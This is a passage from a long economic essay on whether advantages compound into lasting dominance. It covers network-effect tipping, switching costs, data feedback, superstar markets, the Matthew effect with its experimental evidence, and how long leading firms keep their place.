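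Even without multihoming or demand for variety, a market may not tip. In Katz and Shapiro's model, each consumer buys at most one brand and sees no difference between networks of equal size, assumptions that favour monopoly. When the products are incompatible, one firm can hold the whole market only if the network effect is strong enough. A network of everyone who would want the product for its own sake must add at least as much value for each buyer as the keenest buyer would get from the product alone, after production costs. An equal split remains possible even when this condition is met. Which outcome occurs depends partly on buyers' expectations, because people will pay more for the product of a firm they expect to dominate.

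### Switching costs

A switching cost is what a user loses by moving to a rival product, such as the time spent learning new software or transferring files. Like a network effect, it can keep customers with a firm. But Farrell and Klemperer (2007) note in *Coordination and Lock-In* that a switching cost gives the seller power over the same buyer later on, while with a network effect, one buyer's choice gives the seller power over other buyers.

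Switching costs alone do not raise a leader's share. Suppose a firm has 90 per cent of the customers in a market, none of them ever switches, and newcomers replace a tenth of all customers each year. If the newcomers divide evenly between the firm and its rival, the firm's share falls to about 64 per cent in ten years. With a strong network effect, the newcomers would choose the leader too.

Switching costs don't guarantee high profits either. Suppose a service costs $50 a year to supply, customers use it for two years, and switching after the first year costs them $30. A firm can charge $80 in the second year, because a customer who left for a rival would pay at least $50 plus the $30 switching cost. Knowing this, competing firms will cut the first year's price to as little as $20. The customer then pays $100 over the two years, which is what the service costs to supply. *Coordination and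 Lock-In* describes such "competition for the market" as an adequate substitute for ordinary competition in some cases, and sometimes a fiercer one. But it requires several firms able to bid at the start, and a firm that already has most of the customers may face no rival bids.

In Arthur's adoption model, every customer chooses once and keeps the technology, which amounts to an infinite switching cost. Schmalensee argues that much of the later research on network effects made similar assumptions because researchers had durable purchases such as video recorders in mind. Bell's customers in the 1970s rented their equipment and could cancel at little cost, so Rohlfs assumed that people could leave as easily as they joined. Schmalensee thinks Rohlfs's assumption describes many internet services better. He had two video-calling programs on his computer and no reason to care which would become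 more popular. Users of AI models can likewise hold accounts with several developers.

### Feedback from data

Some products improve because the firm learns from its customers' behaviour. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, describes a loop in which more usage produces more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more usage. This loop resembles a network effect, and investors often treat it as one.

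*Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes learning across users from learning within a single user. A music service that learns one listener's taste improves only for that listener. This works like a switching cost, since a rival would have to learn the listener's taste from scratch. Only learning across users improves the product for new customers, and the size of that advantage depends on how quickly the gains from more data diminish.

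A navigation app might estimate how long a journey will take by averaging drivers' reports, each typically wrong by 10 minutes. If the errors are independent, the error of the average falls with the square root of the number of reports, to 1 minute with 100 reports, 6 seconds with 10,000 and 0.6 seconds with a million. A rival with one-hundredth of the leader's million reports would be only about 5 seconds less accurate, which few drivers would notice, whereas a telephone company with one-hundredth of the leader's customers would be nearly useless to most people.

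The gains taper much more slowly if the app has to learn many different things. If the same reports are spread evenly over 10,000 roads, the leader has 100 for each road and the rival has one, so the leader's typical error is 1 minute and the rival's is 10. A data advantage is therefore likely to last longest for rare cases, or where conditions change so fast that old data soon lose their value.

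A data lead protects a firm less than a network effect does, partly because the gains from more data taper off and partly because customers can leave one at a time. A driver who finds a better app benefits from it at once, even if nobody else switches, while a person who leaves a telephone network needs friends to come too. The difference is not absolute. Hagiu and Wright (2020) observe in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* that a product can improve while customers are still using it, so a buyer may prefer the one that looks likely to attract the most users.

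Hagiu and Wright conclude in *Data-enabled learning* that data feedback doesn't always create a network effect, and that when it does, the effect is usually weaker than the standard kind and less likely to lead to lock-in. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, they tell executives that in most instances people "grossly overestimate" the advantage data gives. This judgement is about typical products, and the navigation example shows how much the advantage can vary between two uses of the same data.

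### Superstars and contests for rank

One seller can also take most of a market without any feedback. Sherwin Rosen, an economist at the University of Chicago, explained how in a 1981 paper on the earnings of superstars. First, customers do not regard a larger amount of mediocre work as a substitute for excellent work. If a surgeon were 10 per cent better at saving lives than other surgeons, most patients would pay more than 10 per cent extra, according to the Living Economics summary of Rosen, in *The Economics of Superstars*. Second, technology lets one performer serve many customers at once.

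A surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time, but a recording artist can sell the same performance to any number of listeners. Two pianists, one slightly better than the other, might each fill a 1,000-seat concert hall and earn almost the same. If they sell recordings at the same price, a million listeners could all buy the better pianist's. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* quotes Rosen's observation that incomes differ greatly between first-rank and second-rank performers, although most consumers would struggle to hear more than minor differences between them.

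Robert Frank and Philip Cook (1995) studied a broader group of winner-take-all markets, in which small differences in performance often bring enormous differences in reward. In testimony to the US Congress, Frank contrasted them with piece-rate work, where a worker who assembles 101 widgets in a week earns 1 per cent more than one who assembles 100. In a contest for rank, a sprinter who wins by a hundredth of a second takes the whole first prize. The prize depends on who else is in the race, and the winner doesn't have to serve a larger public than the loser. Frank argues that rewards most often become concentrated when technology extends the best performers' reach, so the two mechanisms often occur together.

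How common such markets have become is less certain. Reason's *Losing Argument*, a hostile review of Frank and Cook's book, criticizes them for supporting their thesis with anecdotes about film stars and athletes. It suggests that stars' pay may have risen because cartels that had held it down, such as the Hollywood studio system, lost their power. These criticisms challenge the claim that winner-take-all markets have spread, but they do not refute Rosen's mechanism.

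Neither mechanism requires past success to help with future success. If the second pianist improves until she is slightly better than the first, the million listeners can buy her next recording. A telephone network that was slightly better than the incumbent might win no customers, because the first to join would have no one to call. A famous pianist may also get more publicity and better bookings, but that is a separate mechanism, cumulative advantage. Under these two mechanisms alone, a superstar's position depends on remaining better than her rivals, so in the argument about power, a huge reward for a small lead is not evidence that the lead will last.

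A high market share is not enough to show that a market has tipped. In *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects*, Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Pradeep Chintagunta model competition between hardware standards and measure tipping as the difference between the market concentration they would expect with and without indirect network effects. Consumers' expectations were also crucial to which product won, according to Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance*.

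### MySpace and Facebook

Social networks have strong direct network effects, and in early 2008 MySpace had twice as many American visitors as Facebook. The research firm comScore recorded what happened next, in figures that International Business Times' *More Americans Prefer Facebook Over MySpace* and ClickZ's *Facebook Doubles, MySpace Visitors Down in November* reported:

| Month | Facebook's US visitors | MySpace's US visitors |
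|---|---|---|
| May 2008 | 35.6 million | 73.7 million |
| May 2009 | 70.3 million | 70.2 million |
| November 2009 | 102.8 million | 63.6 million |

MySpace lost a two-to-one lead in a year. In 2011 its owner, News Corp, sold it for a reported $35 million, less than a tenth of what it had paid, according to a case study published by IFLA, the international federation of library associations.

Facebook and MySpace clearly met one condition for tipping, because their networks were not compatible. But multihoming was cheap, because both sites were free. Facebook gained nearly 35 million American visitors in the year to May 2009, while MySpace lost fewer than 4 million and the whole category of social networking sites grew by only about 15 million, according to comScore figures in Chief Marketer's *Facebook Leapfrogs MySpace, But Not Completely*. Subtracting the category's growth and MySpace's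 losses from Facebook's gain leaves some 16 million, which suggests that many people who already used social networks added Facebook without giving up MySpace. The visitor counts of the ten largest sites add up to about 227 million, but the category had only 147 million different visitors, so the average visitor used at least one and a half sites. Some of those sites, such as Classmates.com, were hardly substitutes for Facebook, and these totals can't be used to work out how many people used both Facebook and MySpace.

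The network effects were also local. Facebook started in universities, a strategy that Schmalensee says it could have taken from Rohlfs's discussion of groups. It needed a critical mass at only one university at a time, because MySpace's millions of members elsewhere mattered little to students who wanted to reach their classmates. Years later the two networks still attracted somewhat different groups. A Nielsen Claritas study found that affluent people were 25 per cent more likely to use Facebook and less affluent people 37 per cent more likely to use MySpace, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *MySpace's Fall from Favor Threatens Deal with Google*. Facebook passed MySpace worldwide in the spring of 2008 while it was still far behind in the United States, the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook edges its way past MySpace* reported.

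A superstar effect could explain part of this, if Facebook was the better site and users moved as they found out. Monthly totals can't separate this explanation from network effects; records of whether people joined soon after their friends did would be better evidence. But a slight difference in quality alone would not explain why universities made such a good starting point. Network effects may also explain why MySpace declined so quickly after its visitor numbers had held steady for a year. *The Last Days of Myspace* (Doctorow, 2022) argues that the effects that drive a network's growth also drive its collapse, as Rohlfs's model predicts for a network that falls below critical mass.

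The Cato Institute's *Debunking Network Effects Bogeyman* rejects the view that network effects create insurmountable barriers to entry, and MySpace's fall is a clear counterexample. This does not mean the barriers are low. Google's later rival to Facebook, Google+, was also free, but it failed. Veiga (2022) attributes this to its improvements being too slight to overcome Facebook's advantage as the incumbent. In his model, network effects lead people to delay moving to a new platform, even when competition appears to be "only one click away". MySpace's fall also did not leave the market evenly divided. By March 2010, Facebook had overtaken even Google in American web visits (Fjell, Foros and Steen, 2010).

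## Cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect

Cumulative advantage is the tendency of past success to bring further success beyond what merit explains, as when a pianist's fame brings better bookings. It arises when people treat past success as a sign of quality, or give resources to those who have already succeeded. Unlike a network effect, it doesn't require audiences to benefit from one another's choices.

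The classic account of cumulative advantage is the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), which drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. When a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, readers remember the famous name, and when the two make the same discovery separately, the famous one usually gets the credit. One physicist was irritated early in his career when well-known colleagues got credit for things he had also worked out, and later suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, which says that those who have will receive more and those who have not will lose even what they have.

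The laureates' testimony is more credible because they were describing an unfairness that worked in their favour, but it can't show how large the effect is. One of Merton's historical examples is closer to a test, because the same paper was judged twice, first without its author's name and then with it. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science turned down the paper when the name was missing, then found merit in it after learning that Lord Rayleigh had written it.

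Merton also pointed to the "41st chair". The French Academy has only forty seats, so it left out Descartes, Molière and Proust, among others. The last person to get in may be little or no better than the first person left out, but only one of them gets the title. A title can bring laboratories, money and good students. Merton used the term cumulative advantage for this wider process, in which "the rich get richer at a rate that makes the poor become relatively poorer". This strong claim implies a growth exponent above 1.

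The Matthew effect occurs only if a success makes a person's later success more likely than it would have been without it. A scientist who wins ten prizes because she was the best in her field all along is not an example. The effect can work through improvements in quality, as when a scientist wins a grant by luck, uses it to buy better equipment and then does better work.

### Why inequality is not enough

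Merton reported that physicists with Nobel prizes scored 85 on a measure of how well other physicists knew their work, while those with no awards scored 17. The prizes may have made the laureates' work more visible, or better physicists may have done work that became better known and won prizes.

Suppose that 1,000 scientists compete for about 250 prizes a year. In one version, half of them are strong and have a 40 per cent chance each year, the rest have a 10 per cent chance, and winning doesn't affect later chances. In the other, all are equally good and have a 25 per cent chance in the first year. Winning then impresses the judges, so in the second year past winners have a 34 per cent chance and everybody else has a 22 per cent chance. The expected record after two years is the same in both versions: 85 people with two prizes, 330 with one and 585 with none.

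More years of data would help in some cases, but in others no amount would be enough. The standard illustration is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each colour's chance of gaining a ball equals its current share of the balls, so the feedback is exactly proportional, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.

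The chance of drawing red twice in a row is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of drawing blue twice is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After two draws, the urn is therefore equally likely to contain one, two or three red balls out of four. The same holds as more balls are added, so when the urn contains 100 balls, any number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely.

By then the shares have almost stopped moving. If red has half the balls, drawing another red raises its share by 4.5 percentage points when there are 10 balls, but by only 0.05 points when there are 1,000. On average, the feedback leaves a colour's share unchanged. A colour with 60 per cent of the balls is more likely to gain share than to lose it, but a loss would be larger than a gain, so its expected share after the next draw is still 60 per cent.

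Proportional feedback therefore preserves an early accident without enlarging it. Red's share may settle at 3 per cent or at 80 per cent. One colour ends up with more than 99 per cent in only about one run in fifty, and neither ever has all the balls. Early accidents also matter less if the urn starts with more balls. If it starts with ten of each colour, red's final share falls between about 29 and 71 per cent in nineteen runs out of twenty.

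Suppose a bag holds biased coins whose chances of landing heads range evenly from 0 to 1, and someone picks one at random and tosses it repeatedly. The coin's bias is a lasting quality, and earlier tosses have no effect on later ones. The chance of heads, heads, tails is one in twelve. The chance of red, red, blue from the urn is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, which is also one in twelve. The two processes give equal probabilities for every possible sequence, so a person who saw only the results could never tell whether feedback or lasting quality had produced them.

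An experimenter can tell them apart by intervening. Adding one red ball at the start raises red's expected share of the urn from a half to two-thirds, whereas writing an extra head into the coin's record does not affect the next toss. To detect a Matthew effect, researchers need to give people successes they did not earn, or find cases where people succeeded by luck.

### Growing networks and newcomers

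Pólya's urn is limited to two colours, but new scientists, websites and firms appear all the time. In *Emergence of scaling in random networks* (1999), Barabási and Albert described a network that grows one node at a time. Each new node links to existing nodes, and a node's chance of receiving a link is proportional to the number it already has. They called this preferential attachment. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that earlier models, including one that Price published in 1976, already contained the idea.

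*Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* (Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, 2000) models a network in which a node's chance of gaining a new link varies with k^p, where k is the number of links it already has and p corresponds to the growth exponent. The table gives the long-run results when each new node makes one link, with rough figures for the largest node in a network of a million nodes.

| Growth exponent | Spread of links | Nodes with ten or more links | Links of the largest node |
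|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each extra link halves the number of nodes | 1 in 512 | About 20 |
| 1 | Power law | 1 in 55 | About 1,000 |
| Above 1 | One node dominates | Almost none | Eventually, nearly all |

In a power law, doubling the number of links divides the number of nodes with that many links by a fixed factor, here about eight. Nodes with very many links are rare, but much less rare than when newcomers choose at random. Exponents between 0 and 1 give intermediate results, in which nodes with very many links are scarcer than any power law would allow.

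Even at an exponent of 1, no node takes over the network. One end of each new link always belongs to the newcomer, so older nodes compete only for the other end. With t nodes in the network, a node with k links gains new ones at a rate of about k/2t. The oldest node's links therefore grow roughly as the square root of t, to about 10 when there are 100 nodes and 1,000 when there are a million, while the share of the network it reaches falls from about a tenth to a thousandth. Under proportional feedback, shares settle when the set of competitors is fixed, but the leader's share shrinks when newcomers keep arriving with links of their own.

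When the exponent is above 1, one node eventually has links to almost every other. In *Organization of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky and Redner found that when it is above 2, the first node has some chance of receiving every link that newcomers ever make. By their formula, that chance is about 27 per cent at an exponent of 3.

In Barabási and Albert's simulations, a power law appeared only when the exponent was exactly 1. A power law in real data is still weak evidence of preferential attachment, though researchers often rely on it. Lasting differences in talent can also produce a power law if small differences in talent bring large differences in reward, as in Rosen's superstar markets. *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment* (Krapivsky and Krioukov, 2008) adds that a network with an exponent above 1 can appear to follow a power law for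 a very long time before one node dominates, and that such models can match the structure of the real Internet. The distribution of sizes at one moment may therefore reflect either stable inequality or an early stage of a very slow takeover.

### Giving away success

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let the same music market develop several times from the same starting point. They built a website where 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality. The researchers randomly assigned the other visitors to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the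 same world had downloaded each song. The counts in each world started at zero.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the visitors who chose independently, and different songs did well in different worlds. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid as before, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts (2009) later obtained similar results with a very different group of participants.

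These worlds show that social influence increases inequality, but the counts in each world still reflected listeners' actual choices. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts tested the effect of false popularity by showing visitors counts that inverted the songs' true popularity. Among the 12,207 participants, most songs' false popularity, high or low, became real over time, but the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole.

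van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, moved from an artificial market to real websites. Healy (2014), in *Success Breeds Success up to a Point*, lists them as the fundraising site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org. The researchers chose people or projects at random and gave them an early success of the kind each site offered, such as money for a Kickstarter project or signatures for a petition. Because the choice was random, hidden quality could not explain why the recipients did better afterwards.

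Recipients did better overall, but larger gifts were not much more useful than small ones. Twice as much funding did not bring twice as much later success, according to University College London's *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014). Stony Brook University's *Study Shows Success Breeds Success* reports the stronger result that greater initial success did not produce greater later success. Soong Moon Kang, one of the researchers, said that the initial boost matters most and does much more for people who start with very little. If the effect of a gift grows more slowly than the gift, the growth exponent is below 1, at least over the range of gifts the researchers tested.

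The petitions gave the weakest result. The 2014 experiment used 200 of them and found no significant effect of the added signatures. In a second attempt, reported in *Success Breeds Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues posted 400 petitions that differed only in controlled ways, with a wider range of starting signature counts. Petitions that began with more signatures attracted more, but the effect was small. They conclude that popularity counts may play only a minor role in the outcome of collective action.

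People sometimes push back against the crowd's judgment. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 comments on a discussion site to start with one upvote, one downvote or neither. An initial upvote led to more upvotes, while an initial downvote led to more downvotes but also to enough extra upvotes to cancel them out. *Social information decreases giving in late-stage fundraising campaigns* combines records from a fundraising site with two experiments and finds a different effect, in which people give less to a campaign near its goal if they can see what others have given.

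### Prizes and narrow misses

An online gift is small compared with the honours Merton had in mind. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, studied 424 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research foundation, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. Appointment brings prestige and a large research budget. To isolate the effect of prestige, the researchers counted new citations to papers the scientists had published before their appointment, since the money could not have improved those papers. They paired 3,636 of these papers with papers by scientists who had won early-career prizes but not this appointment. The two papers in each pair came from the same journal and year, and had attracted citations at almost the same rate until the appointment.

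For most older papers, the appointment made little or no difference. Papers from the year just before it received about 24 extra citations over the next ten years, compared with a total of 68 for similar papers by the other scientists. That gain would move a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st. It was larger in less prestigious journals and newer areas of science, where readers had less evidence of quality, and smaller for winners who were already eminent. *The HHMI Bump*, an article in The Scientist about the study's 2014 journal version, gives a lower figure of 12 per cent for papers published just before the award.

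The result also shows how easily a study can overestimate the effect. Papers that the investigators wrote after their appointment had a clear advantage when Azoulay and his co-authors compared them with papers by scientists of similar standing. More than a third of that advantage disappeared when they compared each paper only with one from the same journal.

Merton's 41st chair suggests a different test, because luck plays a large part in who gets the last place. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) examined a Dutch programme that awards €250,000 to researchers who have recently finished a PhD. Reviewers score the proposals, and everyone above a threshold wins. Applicants just above and just below the threshold have nearly the same scores, so the main difference between them is the grant.

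Of the narrow winners, 26 per cent later won a mid-career grant from the same programme, compared with 10 per cent of the narrow losers. After eight years the narrow winners had received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to have become full professors (28 per cent, compared with 19 per cent).

Only 40 per cent of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59 per cent of the narrow winners. The success rates among those who applied were therefore about 25 per cent for losers and 44 per cent for winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about 15 per cent of them would have won a mid-career grant. The difference in applications explains between about 30 and 50 per cent of the gap in grants won, depending on how one divides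 it, and past winners' higher success rate when they applied explains the rest. The first grant did not measurably increase publications or citations, so it seems to have helped winners in some way other than improving their research record.

The effect looks much smaller elsewhere. Researchers repeated the comparison with fourteen programmes run by six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and Britain. Overall, 26 per cent of early winners received later funding, compared with 15 per cent of early losers. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent. Most of the overall gap therefore came from prior differences between the applicants. The estimate near the line is uncertain, with about a 9 per cent probability that winning had no benefit. A statistical model of all 109,624 applications supported a moderate positive effect, but this came from winners applying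 more often, as past funding did not improve their review scores.

Most of these programmes had no sharp threshold, and the data did not follow applicants who moved to another funder, so the Dutch comparison is more reliable. But it covers only one country, where a single programme is the main source of money for young researchers. Rejection may do less damage where applicants have other sources of funding. The effect was less evident at Canada's main health research funder, which offers bridging grants to strong applicants who just miss out.

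### The size of the effect

There is strong evidence that success can cause further success, but much weaker evidence for Merton's stronger claim that the gap keeps growing in relative terms. The gift experiments suggest an exponent below 1, as does the finding that a prize helps already eminent scientists least. The Dutch funding gap grew from about €40,000 after four years to €180,000 after eight, but it would also have grown if winners had kept a constant advantage in their chances of winning grants. The winners' later grants were no larger than the losers', and about three-quarters of the narrow winners did not win the mid-career grant.

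The effect can still account for a good deal of inequality. The €180,000 gap equals 40 per cent of the difference in later funding between the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked Dutch applicants. But hundreds of scientists share that money, and none receives close to all of it. Merton thought eminence might work like a ratchet, so that a scientist who reaches a certain standing rarely falls far below it, though newcomers may still overtake them. A Nobel laureate, for example, keeps the title for life even if others become the leading figures in the field.

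These studies mostly measured small advantages given to people near the start. We can learn little from a donation to a new Kickstarter project about what an extra million dollars does for a project that already has ten million. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real cultural markets, which have advertising and critics, than on their website. There is also little evidence on the route that most resembles using power to gain more power, in which success brings in money for better equipment and staff. The prize study excluded that route by design. The Dutch study found no sign of it in the winners' publications, but a grant of €250,000 may be too small to change what a scientist can do.

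Krapivsky and Krioukov's result is a further reason for caution, because any of these studies could have missed an exponent slightly above 1. Such an exponent would also take a very long time to produce a single winner, and the leader would have to remain in the competition throughout.

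## How long leading firms stay on top

A small advantage takes time to compound, and most companies don't last long. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied 26,561 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They measured each company's lifespan from when it first reported sales to when it stopped. Typically, half of a group of companies had stopped reporting sales after about ten years, however old they were to begin with.

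### The risk of disappearing

The estimated half-life depends on how one treats companies that were still alive in 2009. Leaving them out gives 7 years, which is too short because it omits the companies that lasted longest. Three methods that include them give between 10.5 and 11.9 years. The database records almost no deaths in its first twenty years, which suggests it left out many companies that failed, but dropping the years before 1975 changed the estimates by less than two years.

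A company's risk of death stayed roughly constant as it aged, and the pattern was similar in every business sector. Companies were somewhat safer in their first few years on the stock market, perhaps because selling shares had just brought in capital.

If each year in business made the next one safer, a company's risk of disappearing would fall with age. The risk should fall even without such feedback, because the weakest companies disappear first. A constant risk is therefore evidence against a strong advantage from survival, unless something cancels the advantage out. Daepp and colleagues mention two candidates from earlier research. Companies may accumulate rules and stale business relationships as they age, or adapt so well to one set of conditions that they suffer when conditions change. An old company might then lose as much to rigidity as it gains from experience. The argument about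 power depends on the net effect, which determines whether a lead lasts.

Even if a company's annual risk of failure falls as it ages, the company may still be certain to fail eventually. Let H(t) be the sum of a company's annual risks up to age t. The proportion of companies that survive to age t is e^(−H(t)), so some companies can last for ever only if H(t) never rises above some ceiling. The table compares three hypothetical groups of companies, each of which loses half its members in the first ten years.

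| Years | Constant risk | Risk of 1/(10 + age) a year | Risk that halves every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 25% | 33% | 35% |
| 50 | 3% | 17% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Long run | 0% | 0% | 25% |

In the second group the annual risk falls from 10 per cent at the start to 5 per cent after ten years and 1 per cent after ninety, but every company still disappears in the end. In the third group the risk falls fast enough for a quarter of the companies to survive for ever.

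Daepp and colleagues calculate that if companies faced a constant risk of dying of about 10 per cent a year, some 4,500 out of 100 million would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries, so the risk must be lower for some. Even those may eventually fail. Kongo Gumi, reputedly the oldest company in the world, dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

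These figures are hard to apply to dominance, because death in this study seldom means failure. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45 per cent of the deaths, and bankruptcies and liquidations for only 8 per cent. Most of the others left the stock market or disappeared for reasons the study groups as "other". If the half-life is ten years, and companies lost to mergers would otherwise have faced the same risks as the rest, the half-life would be about 18 years without mergers and 125 years if only bankruptcies and liquidations counted.

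A merger can also make a leader stronger. When the largest firm in an industry buys its two closest rivals, the data show two deaths, although one firm now controls more of the market. When a rival buys the leader, the leader's factories and brands may keep their position under a new owner. The constant risk of exit therefore shows that few companies stay independent and listed for long, but it doesn't show that few positions of power last. That risk also describes all listed companies, most of which never led their industry. Companies that were larger when they entered the database tended to live longer.

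### A century of large manufacturers

In *Superstar Firms Through the Generations*, Ma, Pugsley and colleagues (2025) traced the origins of the largest American manufacturing and mining companies in 1917, 1955 and 2018, ranking them by assets in 1917 and by sales in the later years. Companies founded between about 1880 and 1920 were the most common in all three lists, so the median age rose from 30 in 1917 to 57 in 1955 and 98 in 2018.

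Most of the largest companies did not stay on top for a century. Of the 388 largest in 1955, only 21 per cent were still among the 388 largest in 2018. Another 21 per cent had become part of a company on the later list, as Quaker Oats had when PepsiCo bought it. Foreign companies had bought 22 per cent, and the remaining 36 per cent had dropped off the list in other ways. Counting a purchase as survival overstates how many lasted, since some companies were failing when they were sold, such as National Steel, which U.S. Steel bought out of bankruptcy.

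Companies of the same generation kept their place on the list as a group, though many individual companies were replaced by others of similar age. The 1955 list had 37 companies founded in the 1910s. Nine of them were still there in 2018, along with 29 others founded in the same decade. The 2018 list had 137 companies founded from 1880 to 1920, and only 50 of those had been among the top 388 in 1955. Harley-Davidson, Clorox and Xerox were among those that rose later.

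Ma and colleagues explain this with a model in which new methods of large-scale production became cheaper to adopt in the late nineteenth century. New companies could build themselves around these methods, while older ones were too rigid to change. Learning by doing gave the new companies a modest lead over companies that came later. Ordinary luck kept changing which companies in this generation were on top. The model reproduces both the long-lived generation and the turnover within it.

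Two alternative explanations fitted less well. If fast market growth had been the cause, the leading generation in 2018 would have dated from the 1960s, shortly before growth slowed. If entry had become more expensive, the model could favour companies from around 1900 over earlier ones only with so much turnover that no company would have appeared on both the 1955 and 2018 lists. But the researchers set the model's parameters to match the ages and shares they had observed, so its success shows only that learning could have produced the pattern.

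The pattern is not universal either. Germany's largest manufacturers resemble America's, but no generation of British companies stayed dominant. Nor did any generation of American retailers and wholesalers. The model fits their data best when it assumes they gain nothing from learning, perhaps because rivals can copy a shop more easily than a factory. Yet individual retailers stayed on top about as well as manufacturers. Nine of the 50 largest retailers in the mid-1950s were still among the 50 largest in 2018, and other companies on the 2018 list had bought 14 more. The feedback argument requires individual companies to stay on top, which they can evidently do even when no generation stays dominant.

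Large service companies may yet produce a lasting generation of their own. Most of the current ones were founded between the 1960s and the 1980s, and their median age in 2018 was 43, not much older than the manufacturers were in 1917. Ma and colleagues think it will take several more decades to find out.

### The largest firms in sixty countries

*Impediments to the Schumpeterian Process in the Replacement of Large Firms*, by Faccio and McConnell, examines how many leading firms kept their position over about a century. The title refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's argument that new firms with new ideas continually destroy old ones. Faccio and McConnell used business directories from around 1910 to find the 20 largest firms in each of 60 countries, or fewer where records were thin. They measured size by book equity, the accounting value of what a company owns minus what it owes. Of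 these 1,115 firms, 152 (13.6 per cent) were still among their country's 20 largest in 2018.

In a quarter of the countries, at least 25 per cent of the leading firms kept their place, but in the United States, Japan and Venezuela together only one did, the telephone company AT&T. Eleven of the countries later came under communist rule, which abolished most private business. Without them, the overall share of leaders that kept their place rises to 16.2 per cent.

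Faccio and McConnell also followed leading firms over two shorter periods. The last column of the table gives the half-life each result implies, assuming the yearly risk of losing a place is constant.

| Leading firms | Period | Still leading at the end | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 388 largest US manufacturers and miners | 1955–2018 | 21% | 28 years |
| 50 largest US retailers and wholesalers | mid-1950s–2018 | 18% | 25 years |
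| 20 largest firms in each of 60 countries | c. 1910–2018 | 13.6% | 38 years |
| 20 largest listed firms in each of 29 countries | 1980–2018 | 25.0% | 19 years |
| 20 largest listed firms in each country studied | 2000–2018 | 43.8% | 15 years |

All these half-lives are longer than the ten-year half-life of an ordinary listed company, even though keeping a high rank is harder than continuing to report sales. Part of the difference comes from how mergers are treated. For the firms of 1910, Faccio and McConnell followed a merged company under its new name. When a firm was bought, they followed the buyer if the firm had been important enough to appear in the buyer's published history.

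In the cross-country rows, the implied half-life is longer for longer periods. If leaders had kept losing their places at the rate seen between 2000 and 2018, fewer than 1 per cent of the 1910 leaders would have remained. So either some leaders are much safer than others, or leaders become safer over time.

Both explanations come close to the recorded figures of 44, 25 and 14 per cent after 18, 38 and 108 years. Suppose one leader in seven never loses its place and the rest have a half-life of about 12 years. The proportions remaining would be 44, 23 and 14 per cent. Now suppose instead that all leaders face the same risk, which falls as the years pass according to the formula 1/(14 + years). The proportions would be 44, 27 and 11 per cent. (This treats every firm as if it had just reached the top when the period began.)

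In the first explanation, the durable leaders were different from the start, so no feedback is involved. In the second, each year at the top makes the next one safer. As with the urn and the bag of biased coins, we cannot tell from totals like these which is right, but after 500 years 14 per cent of the leaders would remain under the first explanation and 3 per cent under the second. The apparent fall in risk may also be partly an artefact, because the samples differ in their countries and their treatment of mergers, and a firm that dropped out of the top 20 and came back counts as having stayed.

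Firms that started larger were also more likely to stay on top. Among the 1910 leaders, a firm one standard deviation larger than another in the same country was 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to keep its place. In the 1980 sample, a quarter of the firms in the top 20 were also in the top 20 in 2018, compared with about 1 in 70 of the other listed firms. Increasing returns could explain this pattern, but a larger firm also starts further above the cut-off, so it would take longer to fall out of the top 20 even if its size gave it no advantage in growth.

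### Political connections

Faccio and McConnell also found that political connections helped leading firms keep their place. In the 19 countries with suitable records, about 10 per cent of the 1910 leaders did so, and a firm's chance rose by 11.5 percentage points if one of its officers or directors was a member of parliament or of the government. Working in a new industry, such as electricity or motor cars, made no clear difference over the century, and neither did having directors who also sat on the boards of other large firms.

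Italian records from 1911 show no sign that firms with politicians on their boards were more profitable, which is evidence against the explanation that politicians simply joined the best companies. Connections also helped only in countries that restricted both foreign trade and flows of foreign capital, and excellent firms should not need such barriers. Fiat, the Italian car maker, had both political connections and trade protection. One of its founders became a senator in 1923, and in 1930 Italy raised its tariff on imported cars from 60 per cent to more than 100 per cent. Fiat was Italy's 48th largest company in 1911 and among the top 20 in 1980, 2000 and 2018.

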